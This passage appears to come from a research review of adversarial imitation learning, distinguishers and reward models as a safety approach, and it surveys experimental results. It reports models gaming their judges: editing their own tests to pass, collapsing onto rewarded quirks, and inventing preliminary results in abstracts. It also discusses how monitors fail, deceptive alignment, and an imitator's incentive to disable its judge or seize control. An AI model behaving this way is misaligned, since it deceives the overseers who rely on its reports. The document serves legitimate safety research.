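Constantly retraining the judge on a fixed set of real videos did not by itself prevent collapse. With a fixed target, the generator first improved, then began to produce nearly still videos, which score well for consistency because each frame looks much like the next.

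One version gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9, but the judge gave both real and generated videos only about 0.55, so training pushed the generator to raise its score at every step. In the more stable version, the generator only had to score as well as a real video made for the same description. It did so 44% of the time, and in those cases training stopped pushing it to score higher. Another training term pushed its videos to resemble the real ones in the features that the judge used.

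This supports imitation over maximisation, since a generator that only has to match real examples is under less pressure to exploit the judge's flaws. But Su and colleagues report the stable version only up to step 600, whereas they followed the slower of the two fixed-target runs to step 750, by which point it had collapsed. They also trained their judge, unlike an ordinary distinguisher, to rank good real videos above poor ones, because a judge that only separates real from generated videos may rely on harmless traces of the generator.

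Retraining once helps much less. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model as a counsellor and listed the habits that its reward model had wrongly encouraged. (Reward hacking means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend.) They added about 15,000 pairs of answers that showed these habits to the reward model's original 30,000 examples, retrained it and froze it again. The new reward model was exploited too, mostly through different habits. Its accuracy on the usual test barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Pathak and Dufour's image generators had likewise replaced one set of flaws with another when trained against frozen classifiers.

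This evidence supports the reply to Barak that retraining reduces exploitation, as well as Barak's point that it does not guarantee good outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that adapting the judge is not enough if the judge and the learner settle on a new, less visible form of reward hacking. None of these experiments used a distinguisher that only had to tell a human from a machine, so they are indirect evidence about Christiano's scheme.

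### Keeping the imitator close to its starting point

If a judge is unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, developers can try to stop the imitator from producing them. They usually do this with a KL penalty, as Christiano suggested. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not change the gold score at any given distance.

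Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a model can usefully move. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of ln N.

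The limit on K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit only from about 7.6 to 14.5. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. An operator who can provide only a modest number of judgements should limit optimisation against them accordingly.

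A strict limit can also prevent useful learning. Su and colleagues trained a video generator against a frozen judge. Without a limit tying the generator to real data, its videos began to blur by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. When they added the limit, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 steps.

### Adding known answers and new penalties

A small amount of reliable information can make a judge much harder to exploit. In the maths experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when the evaluator had 10% of the answers, and fell only slightly when it had 1%. They suggest that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness in place. The logarithm in the reward may also help. If the evaluator assigns a wrong answer a 90% chance of being correct, the reward is −0.1,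 but if the answer key lowers that probability to one in a million, the reward is −13.8. Saunders's proposal also relies on rare checks with large penalties.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used known answers to retrain the judge, a reward model, during training. A program picked out a correct solution from the language model's attempts, and another model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learned to prefer the original. The program suited this job because 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of all correct ones. The reported gain in average accuracy was small, at 0.54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

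Both methods need tasks with answers that someone can check. For a task such as writing an explanation, the operator would have to judge the work personally. Checking 1% of cases might be feasible during training, but that is a thousand times the 0.001% rate in Christiano's example for everyday use.

For tasks without clear answers, Baldo and colleagues added penalties as new exploits appeared. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 responses and their scores, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could write one new penalty. Another model then checked every response against the list of penalties and subtracted 0.5 from its score for each match.

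Without penalties, the share of the counsellor's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A second model, trained to write stories, began using the word "galactic" in nearly all of them. With penalties, the counsellor scored 3.80 on a separate test of counselling after 200 steps, compared with 3.37 without them, and the story writer scored 60.5, compared with 54.8. Both models trained with penalties got lower scores from their reward models than the versions trained without them, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the worse models.

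This method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses and another model has recognised it as bad. The method would have helped little against an exploit that looked like good work.

A fixed penalty is sometimes enough. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports training a model on coding tasks while a frozen monitor, built from an earlier version of the model, reduced the reward for suspected cheating. Cheating stayed rare in all three runs, and the model passed more tests honestly than one trained without the monitor. A simpler monitor, a linear probe, suppressed cheating about as well. Neither monitor had to judge the quality of the code, which may have given the model less to exploit than a reward model that scores whole answers would. The runs were also fairly short, at 720 steps, and the model might have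 found a way past the monitors with more training.

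## Language models trained against a distinguisher in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models against a distinguisher that has to tell an expert's answers from the model's own. These experiments test Christiano's training signal more directly than the work on reward models does, but none has an operator who adapts to the machine.

Most of the groups compare their method with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Training with a verifier is the standard way to teach models to reason about maths and code, but many tasks have no verifier. Some researchers therefore use the distinguisher as the only source of reward. Others keep the verifier and use the distinguisher for qualities that the verifier does not check, such as whether a bug fix looks like one a programmer would write.

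### Learning to reason from finished answers

When a model reasons before it answers, likelihood training cannot in practice compute the probability of the expert's answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, showed that a learned reward offers a way round this. Suppose a model maximises a reward r(a, q) for giving answer a to question q, minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. Its best distribution over answers is then

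π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) × e^(r(a,q)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a very similar formula to turn a distinguisher into a better likelihood. To make the expert's answers more probable, training should raise the reward on those answers and lower it on the model's own, which is roughly what a distinguisher learns to do. This requires only samples of the model's answers, not their probabilities.

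Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both imitator and distinguisher. The imitator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The distinguisher compares that answer with an expert's, reasons about both, and either chooses the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On maths problems, the distinguisher received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so its best strategy was to declare a tie whenever it was less than 55% sure. The imitator received 1 if the distinguisher mistook its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. Without the option to declare a tie, the distinguisher would have to guess when two answers were equally good, and the imitator's reward would be mostly noise.

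Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. The poetry task used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the expert's answer. GPT-5 also judged the results, and the win rate is how often it preferred the model's poem to the poet's.

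| Task and model size | Likelihood training | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none available |

RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown, where a distinguisher can check an answer with a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, checking an answer may require solving the problem, and RARO stayed 7 to 10 points behind the verifier at the three sizes tested. This fits the explanation Swamy and colleagues favoured, that a judge helps because judging an answer is simpler than producing one.

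The Countdown model had also learned to search. It tried a combination, worked out the result, and moved on if the number was too high or too low. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% when it could write only 256 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096. The likelihood-trained model scored 40.7% at every length, so it was better at the 256-token limit.

The distinguisher was also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the distinguisher chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The distinguisher had therefore learned something about which answers were correct, though its training labels recorded only who wrote each answer.

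The poetry result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 judged each poem on how well it followed its prompt and on its literary quality. A poem can do well on both without passing for human writing.

### Using the expert's reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that included the expert's reasoning. They expected that a distinguisher trained only to tell expert from machine would learn the expert's style. So they labelled the model's reasoning as good whenever it reached the same answer as the expert, and added bad examples by putting deliberate mistakes into copies of the expert's reasoning.

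A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 56% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K collection when training compared its answers with the expert's, but only 31% without that comparison. Checking answers against the expert's is close to using a verifier, so the method's results are weak evidence about how well a distinguisher works alone. The 31% result, which is discouraging, is more relevant to that question.

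With the comparison, the method beat likelihood training in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. On school maths it gained about 14 to 16 points with each of the three models. On medical and general exam questions it gained at most 2.5 points, and Llama 3.1 did worse on both. Fanconi and colleagues chose the best of three versions of their method for each combination, which makes the count more favourable to it. Training with a reward for correct final answers did better than the method in all nine combinations.

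The three versions differed in how often the distinguisher scored the reasoning. Scoring once, at the end, worked best in most cases. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on school maths was 85.8% with one score at the end and 38.4% with a score for every token. In some runs the learned reward rose but accuracy did not.

Scoring every token was better for locating mistakes. When the researchers planted one error in a correct solution, the Llama distinguisher's score dropped most sharply within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. An operator in Christiano's game might find this feedback more useful than a single guess about the whole piece of work.

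GAD, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, distills a stronger proprietary model into a student by training a distinguisher to tell their answers apart. The distinguisher's score trains the student, which has no access to the stronger model's probabilities. Later papers differ on whether this score is GAD's only reward. *Right in the Right Way* describes the distinguisher as replacing the verifier, while Fanconi and colleagues list GAD among methods that also use a verifier.

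### How much a larger distinguisher helps

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes RAL, a method that trains the imitator against a separate distinguisher, which can be larger than the imitator. The distinguisher receives a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single letter to classify the answer as a reference or as the machine's. The imitator's reward is the probability that the distinguisher assigns to "reference".

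They tested it on three tasks that have verifiers, and used the verifiers only to measure the results. An imitator with 0.6 billion parameters multiplied four-digit numbers. Another, with 1.7 billion, did Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model writes its answer into a small program. A third, with 8 billion, worked out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

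| Source of training signal | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, average reward | Chemical formulas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| Verifier and distinguisher multiplied | 92.5% | 0.854 | 77.6% |
| Distinguisher the size of the imitator | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| Larger distinguisher | 94.9% | 0.878 | 81.6% |

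The larger distinguisher had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. In Countdown-Code, an answer scored 1 if it passed and 0.2 if it failed but was in the right format, so the figures for that task are not accuracies.

A distinguisher can reject many wrong answers without solving the problem. For example, the product of 1,234 and 5,678 has to end in 2 and be close to 7 million. Once the imitator's answers pass easy checks like these, the distinguisher has to find harder ones. Bou and colleagues describe this as a curriculum. As evidence, they found that distinguishers tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the correct one, and that this tendency was stronger in larger distinguishers.

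The imitator can also learn more from such scores than from a verifier's. The researchers' reinforcement learning algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight fail, a verifier gives them the same reward and the imitator learns nothing, but a distinguisher can still give near misses higher scores. This may explain the distinguisher's advantage over the verifier on chemical formulas, where the imitator started with low accuracy.

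On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the distinguisher's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error. The runs with a distinguisher also lasted longer, and the researchers report each run's best score on the evaluation problems. A large enough distinguisher therefore seems to have matched the verifier on those two tasks. It clearly beat the verifier on chemical formulas, but likelihood training did much better than either.

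The reference answers for multiplication contained no working, so the model trained on likelihood learned to give the product immediately and did badly. On tasks that need reasoning, a distinguisher can reward any reasoning that leads to a good answer, even though the reference answers don't demonstrate it.

Christiano expected that the distinguisher and imitator would need to be about equally strong. In Countdown-Code, small distinguishers stopped helping or made the imitator worse. The best distinguisher was about 19 times the imitator's size. It did not overwhelm the imitator, perhaps because the researchers paused its training whenever it became too accurate.

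### Writing that passes for a scientist's

Bou and colleagues also tried RAL on writing, where no verifier exists. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a plausible research abstract, without naming a subject, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. They trained one version of the model against a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed Haiku a real abstract beside a generated one and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The model received a reward of 1 whenever Haiku mistook its abstract for the real one.

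The model's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical subject. This is another case of a model over-optimising against a frozen judge. A model trained against a distinguisher that kept learning wrote almost entirely biomedical abstracts, and their variety fell at first but then returned to about its original level.

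The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku had not been trained on the real abstracts and gave an all-or-nothing reward, while the other distinguisher learned from the references and gave a probability.

In the largest experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Its distinguisher had 235 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 real abstracts. Five language models, and people who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD, then tried to pick the generated abstract out of a pair. An evaluator who guessed at random would be fooled half the time.

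| Source of the generated abstract | Human evaluators fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same model before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Likelihood training | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human evaluators did no better than chance against RAL. But the margin of error was about 9 points, and the untrained model already fooled them 44% of the time, so it is unclear how much training helped with people. The language models were much harder to fool and still picked out the generated abstract 65% of the time. An imitator that people can't tell apart from its references may still differ from them in ways that a stronger distinguisher can find.

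One of the abstracts that fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators described preliminary studies in which a new nanomedicine reduced kidney injury in mice, but the model had invented the studies. Real applicants often report early results, so a distinguisher that sees only a title and an abstract rewards the imitator for claiming to have them too. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the imitator and the distinguisher, so that the distinguisher can check the abstract against them.

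### Combining a distinguisher with a verifier

*Right in the Right Way* describes VARL, a method for tasks in which a verifier exists but misses part of what people want. The reward is a product:

reward = 1[correct] × D(φ(y), x)

Here x is the problem, y is the output, and 1[correct] is 1 if y passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. D is the distinguisher's estimate of the probability that y came from the human demonstrations, and φ selects parts of y or summarises it for the distinguisher. An output that fails gets no reward, however human it looks. The distinguisher is trained only on outputs that pass, so it can't rely on failure to tell the model's outputs from the demonstrations.

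The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing outputs. With a perfect distinguisher, that average score is highest, at one half, when the passing outputs have the same distribution as the human ones. Using D itself as the score keeps every reward between 0 and 1. If the score were log(D/(1 − D)), for example, its average would be minus the reverse KL divergence, which is never positive, so a model could raise its reward by failing more often.

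The researchers first tested VARL on bug fixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, each paired with a human's correction. VARL raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training with the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made changes about as small as the human ones.

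Training against the distinguisher alone also led the model to make small changes, but did not improve its accuracy. RAL's successes may therefore depend on the task. It is much easier to tell whether an expression makes 24 than whether a program will pass all its tests. The distinguisher in the bug-fixing experiment was also no larger than the imitator, and Bou and colleagues did not test whether a larger one could learn to recognise working code.

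### Stories, and a distinguisher that measured length

The researchers next trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. No program can check a story, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the verifier. A story passed if Gemini chose it over a human's story for the same prompt. The researchers used a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the final stories, to reduce the chance that the results reflected Gemini's biases.

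VARL raised the share of stories that beat the human one from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. It also produced overwritten stories 30% of the time, which almost never happened with the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones across 15 features such as genre and pacing.

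In this test, the distinguisher compared short descriptions of the stories rather than the stories themselves. Gemini wrote the descriptions, which covered each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When the researchers gave the distinguisher the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The imitator's stories then swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and fewer stories passed.

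Length gave the distinguisher a shortcut, as the irrelevant blocks on the robot's table did. Showing it descriptions of the stories instead removes that shortcut, but also hides whatever the descriptions leave out. For example, if Gemini's descriptions omitted the fact that a story copied whole paragraphs from a novel, the imitator could copy without being detected.

### A model that can edit its own test

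Countdown-Code also gives a model an easy way to cheat. The model receives the puzzle, a blank file for its solution and a second file containing the test. It has to return both files, with the test unchanged. The verifier runs the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. To measure cheating, the researchers also ran each solution against the original test and took the difference between the two pass rates.

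The experiment started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained by maximum likelihood on 15,000 demonstrations. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the demonstrations, and 10% of them hacked the test. Reinforcement learning with the verifier alone then led the model to abandon the arithmetic and edit the test. The hacking rate was above 96% without a KL penalty and with a penalty at either of two strengths. An edited test can reuse most of the original's wording, so a token-by-token penalty may barely penalize the change.

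With VARL, the hacking rate ended at 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the model trained on the original test. Training with the distinguisher alone also led to little hacking, but the model did not get much better at the puzzles.

Under VARL, the hacking rate rose at around step 30 of training and then fell back almost to zero. The researchers hypothesize that once hacks became common, the distinguisher learned to treat them as a sign of the machine.

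A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose a perfect distinguisher sees only whether the model edited the test. A hack always passes, while an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The distinguisher knows that 10% of the demonstrations are hacks. The average rewards then depend on how common hacks are among the imitator's passing outputs:

| Share of passing outputs that are hacks | Score of a hack | Score of an honest solution | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
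|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Hacking earns more reward than honest attempts while it is rare, so it spreads until hacks are very common and honest attempts earn more. As the model improves at arithmetic, its honest attempts succeed more often, which makes honesty more rewarding still.

But the calculation does not predict a rate as low as 1%. Even if honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, hacking would have a higher expected reward until hacks made up about 21% of passing outputs. The real distinguisher may have recognised the small model's hacks by other signs, such as how the model rewrote the test. Or the model may have stopped trying hacks altogether, and so never received the higher reward for rare ones. This would be mode collapse, with a good result because the lost behaviour was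 hacking.

VARL therefore offers no general guarantee against hacking, as the researchers say. The distinguisher favours whatever the demonstrations contain, so if most of them had contained hacks of the test, it would have classified honest solutions as machine-generated.

Multiplying the two scores in the reward was important here. When the researchers added them instead, a hack that the distinguisher recognised at once still earned 1 for passing the edited test, while an honest attempt that failed earned only the distinguisher's score, perhaps 0.5. In bug fixing, adding worked about as well as multiplying, because the verifier did not reward anything that the distinguisher was meant to discourage.

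Bou and colleagues report little editing of the test file in their own Countdown-Code experiments, without giving a rate. Their set-up was a much easier test of honesty, because their reference solutions never changed the file and they told the distinguisher whether each answer had changed it. The verifier's result also has no effect on the reward in RAL, so the imitator had nothing to gain from editing the test. Bou and colleagues attribute the difference from the VARL experiment to the cheating demonstrations used in that experiment.

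### Keeping the two models in balance

Most of these methods were unstable. Without a store of old answers, RARO's distinguisher began to oscillate after about 300 steps, as the imitator cycled through a set of tricks that each worked for a while. Eventually the distinguisher output a tie every time, and the imitator stopped learning. Even with the store, rewards in the poetry task went up and down. In the grant experiment, the share of evaluators who were fooled dropped and recovered repeatedly. Careful engineering reduced the instability in VARL but did not remove it.

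| Technique | What it does | Where researchers used it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Mixes old outputs into the distinguisher's training, so that it remembers past tricks | RARO, VARL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, and RAL's grant experiment | DeepMath accuracy in RARO was 41.3% with it and 35.4% without it |
| Pausing the distinguisher | Skips its updates while it is too accurate, so that the imitator can catch up | VARL, above 80% accuracy; RAL, above 75% or 90% | No separate test |
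| Slow weight updates | Uses a second copy of the distinguisher to give rewards, and moves it only slightly towards the latest version each time | RAL's grant experiment | No separate test |
| Ties | Gives a steady reward when the distinguisher cannot choose | RARO | DeepMath accuracy was 41.3% with ties and 38.6% without them |

The evidence is strongest for the replay buffer, which is consistent with Christiano's advice to train against all the imitator's past strategies. The effect of ties is less certain, since each accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Fanconi and colleagues also varied the limit on the size of each reward, another common precaution, and found no consistent effect.

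RARO also depended on letting the distinguisher reason before it chose. Without reasoning, it output a tie every time, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when it saw one answer at a time instead of a pair. RAL's distinguisher worked without reasoning first or comparing pairs, so these features are not necessary for every task. However, it had the advantage of being larger than the imitator in the best runs.

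Each training step in RARO took 15–32% longer than with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps to reach the same accuracy on Countdown. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL needed a distinguisher larger than the imitator to match training with a verifier, which increases the compute needed for training. Developers can discard the distinguisher once training ends.

### Small models, short tasks and visible hacks

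The imitators in these experiments had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. A more capable imitator could be better at the task but also better at finding flaws in its distinguisher. In RARO's results on Countdown, accuracy was lower with 3 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion. The same thing happened with a verifier, so the distinguisher was probably not the cause.

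The tasks were also short, each consisting of one question and one answer with at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning. The imitator did not have to take a long series of actions in which an early mistake changes the situations it faces later. Adversarial imitation should have its greatest advantage over likelihood training in a long series of actions, but a distinguisher would also have the most to check there.

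In Countdown-Code, the hack was easy to see because the edited test was part of the output. A cheating programmer could instead write ordinary-looking code that works only for the tested cases. VARL's distinguisher would have to recognise the flaw to penalise it, and the bug-fixing experiment suggests that a distinguisher of the imitator's size is poor at judging whether code works. The verifier would pass the program too, so multiplying the two scores would not help.

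None of the experiments examined a learner that understands its own training. Such a learner could hack only when it was sure no distinguisher would see the result, and still earn the same reward as an honest one. The 1% hacking rate was measured on prompts like those used in training, so either kind of learner could have produced it. There is no particular reason to suspect a 3-billion-parameter model of this, but it is a concern for the stronger systems Christiano had in mind.

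The experts' role in the game is also largely untested. Language models wrote the Countdown and Countdown-Code demonstrations, so an imitator that fooled the distinguisher there was passing for another language model. People wrote the poems, stories, bug fixes and most or all of the scientific abstracts, but they had finished before training began, so they could not change how they worked when the distinguisher detected something the imitator could not copy.

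## Whether behaviour that passes for human is safe

Suppose training succeeds, and no available distinguisher can tell the imitator from the operator. Christiano expected such an imitator to be reasonably safe, because it would avoid actions that the operator would almost never take. The argument rests on four claims:

1. The operator would not cause a catastrophe.
2. The distinguisher would notice if the imitator caused one.
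3. Training against the distinguisher therefore removes catastrophic behaviour.
4. The imitator goes on behaving this way after training, in whatever situations it meets.

Hidden messages and plagiarism cast doubt on the claim that the distinguisher would notice. Even if it recognised every catastrophe, the imitator could still cause them too rarely for training to correct, or only in situations that training didn't include.

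### The case that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is the most detailed defence of imitation. It covers supervised learning, which includes likelihood training, and addresses only the risk of human extinction.

Their main argument is that an AI that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human, and so easy to distinguish from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an advanced model towards good imitation, so they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain in detail how training would fail.

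In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no evidence of what people would do with that power. Another participant replied that very few people would want even $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. The first commenter said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted it, but was fairly confident that most people would not choose extinction. The argument that behaviour that passes for human is safe is therefore much weaker for disasters short of extinction, since an imitator could copy someone who would misuse great power without wanting everybody dead.

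Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous anyway. One, which they trace to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a model may have to work out plans as a person would in order to predict what that person will do. Its planner might then find that the best way to reach its ends is to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is not the same as carrying it out. If the model is predicting how someone would order computer parts, its planner may produce a list of emails, but this only puts values into the computer's memory. An imitator that acts does send its final output, but that output is its prediction of what the person would send.

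### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitator is especially likely to contain a dangerous planner. A flexible model trained on human decisions should learn roughly the process that produced them, including planning, but probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the AI learns the same way of planning without the limit. The planner it learns may then have instrumental goals, meaning aims such as gaining resources that help with almost any other goal.

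Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all the human data, and people do not act like unlimited planners. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but would not first take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. They expect an advanced learner to make any small change to its explanation that would fit the data better.

A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* made a similar point in terms of probabilities. If a person were a superhuman planner, they would be expected to do something like take over the world, whatever their goal. Their ordinary behaviour therefore rules out that hypothesis almost at once. Krueger called this a very good argument but pictured a neural network learning in jumps. It might learn to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

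The reply also depends on having data in which the two kinds of planner would act differently. If an office assistant has no realistic way to gain power, a planner with unlimited ambitions might file the same documents as a person. The difference would appear only when the planner had a chance to gain power, such as by finding the password to a more powerful computer, and the training data might contain few such cases. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was, and granted that an approximate copy might be good enough or that developers could use only kinds of model that don't plan.

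A distinguisher provides another answer to Krueger. A corrigible operator, meaning one willing to accept correction from the people in charge, would not seize the AI laboratory by force. If an imitator tried to, a distinguisher would not need to be very capable to tell it from the operator. This works well for obvious acts. To catch a subtle plan, the distinguisher would have to identify the plan's purpose, perhaps by examining the imitator's internal workings, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

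### What changes when a judge supplies the reward

Cohen and Hutter's main argument suits adversarial imitation well, because a distinguisher is trained directly to detect behaviour that no human would produce. Their replies to the objections are harder to apply here, since they rely on features of supervised learning.

One of those features is that the model's task ends once it makes its prediction. Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner inside the model would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation. The simplest way for it to understand its situation would therefore be as a short calculation with no consequences beyond the prediction. But a method such as GAIL rewards a learner partly for what its actions lead to, so the learner has to recognise that its actions have later effects.

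The same difficulty arises with deceptive alignment, a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, a model contains a planner with aims of its own that knows it is in training. It imitates the human well so that training will leave it unchanged, then pursues its aims once training is over. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that this would happen to an imitator:

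- The planner has no need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training update, so the beliefs behind the deception would not arise naturally.
- Some other part of the network must be predicting the human, and the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output. A fixed "yes" would do the job equally well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use.

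They admit that their argument about the planner's parameters is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples were about reinforcement learning, not imitation. But adversarial imitation usually trains language models by reinforcement learning, so that point gives little reassurance about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, which could include a planner's decision to cooperate for now.

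A learner might also benefit from interfering with its judge. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* suggested that the imitator in Christiano's game would have an incentive to take over the world and shut off the distinguisher. The participant then qualified this, because the distinguisher in an ordinary GAN affects the generator only through weight updates, and the generator has no belief that the distinguisher's output depends on the state of the world. Christiano's game also limits the incentive, since each payoff comes from comparing two actions. An imitator that collected rewards over months would have more to gain from controlling the judge. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents trained for competence as a serious extinction risk. Longer tasks would make an adversarial imitator more like those agents.

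### How inexact a safe copy can be

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) accepted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Christiano hoped to build powerful systems by combining many imitations of people, and Yudkowsky asked how quickly these systems would become unsafe as the imitations became less exact.

The attraction of an exact copy is that it adds nothing unwanted. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can test whether the program solves them. It is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add such a feature, but the risk from an inexact copy depends on how it differs:

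- If the copy behaves exactly like the person but is slightly less intelligent, Yudkowsky thought it would still be fairly safe.
- If its outputs are only close to the person's by a simple numerical measure, a clever system could do harm while staying close.
- If it merely passes for human with a human judge, it could do anything that the judge can't detect.

A distinguisher more capable than a person would catch more. But Yudkowsky thought it would have to be at least as smart as the imitator, and that developers would need a way to know they could trust it. He also argued that exact imitation takes more ability than doing a task well. Copying a Go master's style so closely that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating that master. Developers might therefore have to build an extremely powerful system before they could get an exact copy, and they couldn't rely on exact copying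 to make that system safe.

In his replies, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He wanted imitators that might make many mistakes but would not be searching for ways to cause harm. To get them, he would need an overseer who could recognise harmful side effects, and a way to identify situations where the imitator was likely to behave badly. He said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if either proved impossible.

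An operator can help with part of Yudkowsky's challenge by acting in ways the robot can imitate. If the operator stacks blocks slowly, for example, the robot can resemble them without failing at the task, and the remaining difference between the two is closer to a known difference in ability. This does not help with unwanted features that the distinguisher cannot detect.

### Copies of people in unfamiliar situations

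People rarely cause disasters in ordinary work. *Humans are very reliable agents* uses rough figures for road and air accidents to argue that people are many orders of magnitude more reliable than AI systems were at the time. But even a tiny failure rate matters across enough decisions. If an operator makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the operator would cause one about every 2,700 years. A million perfect copies working at the same speed would cause about one a day.

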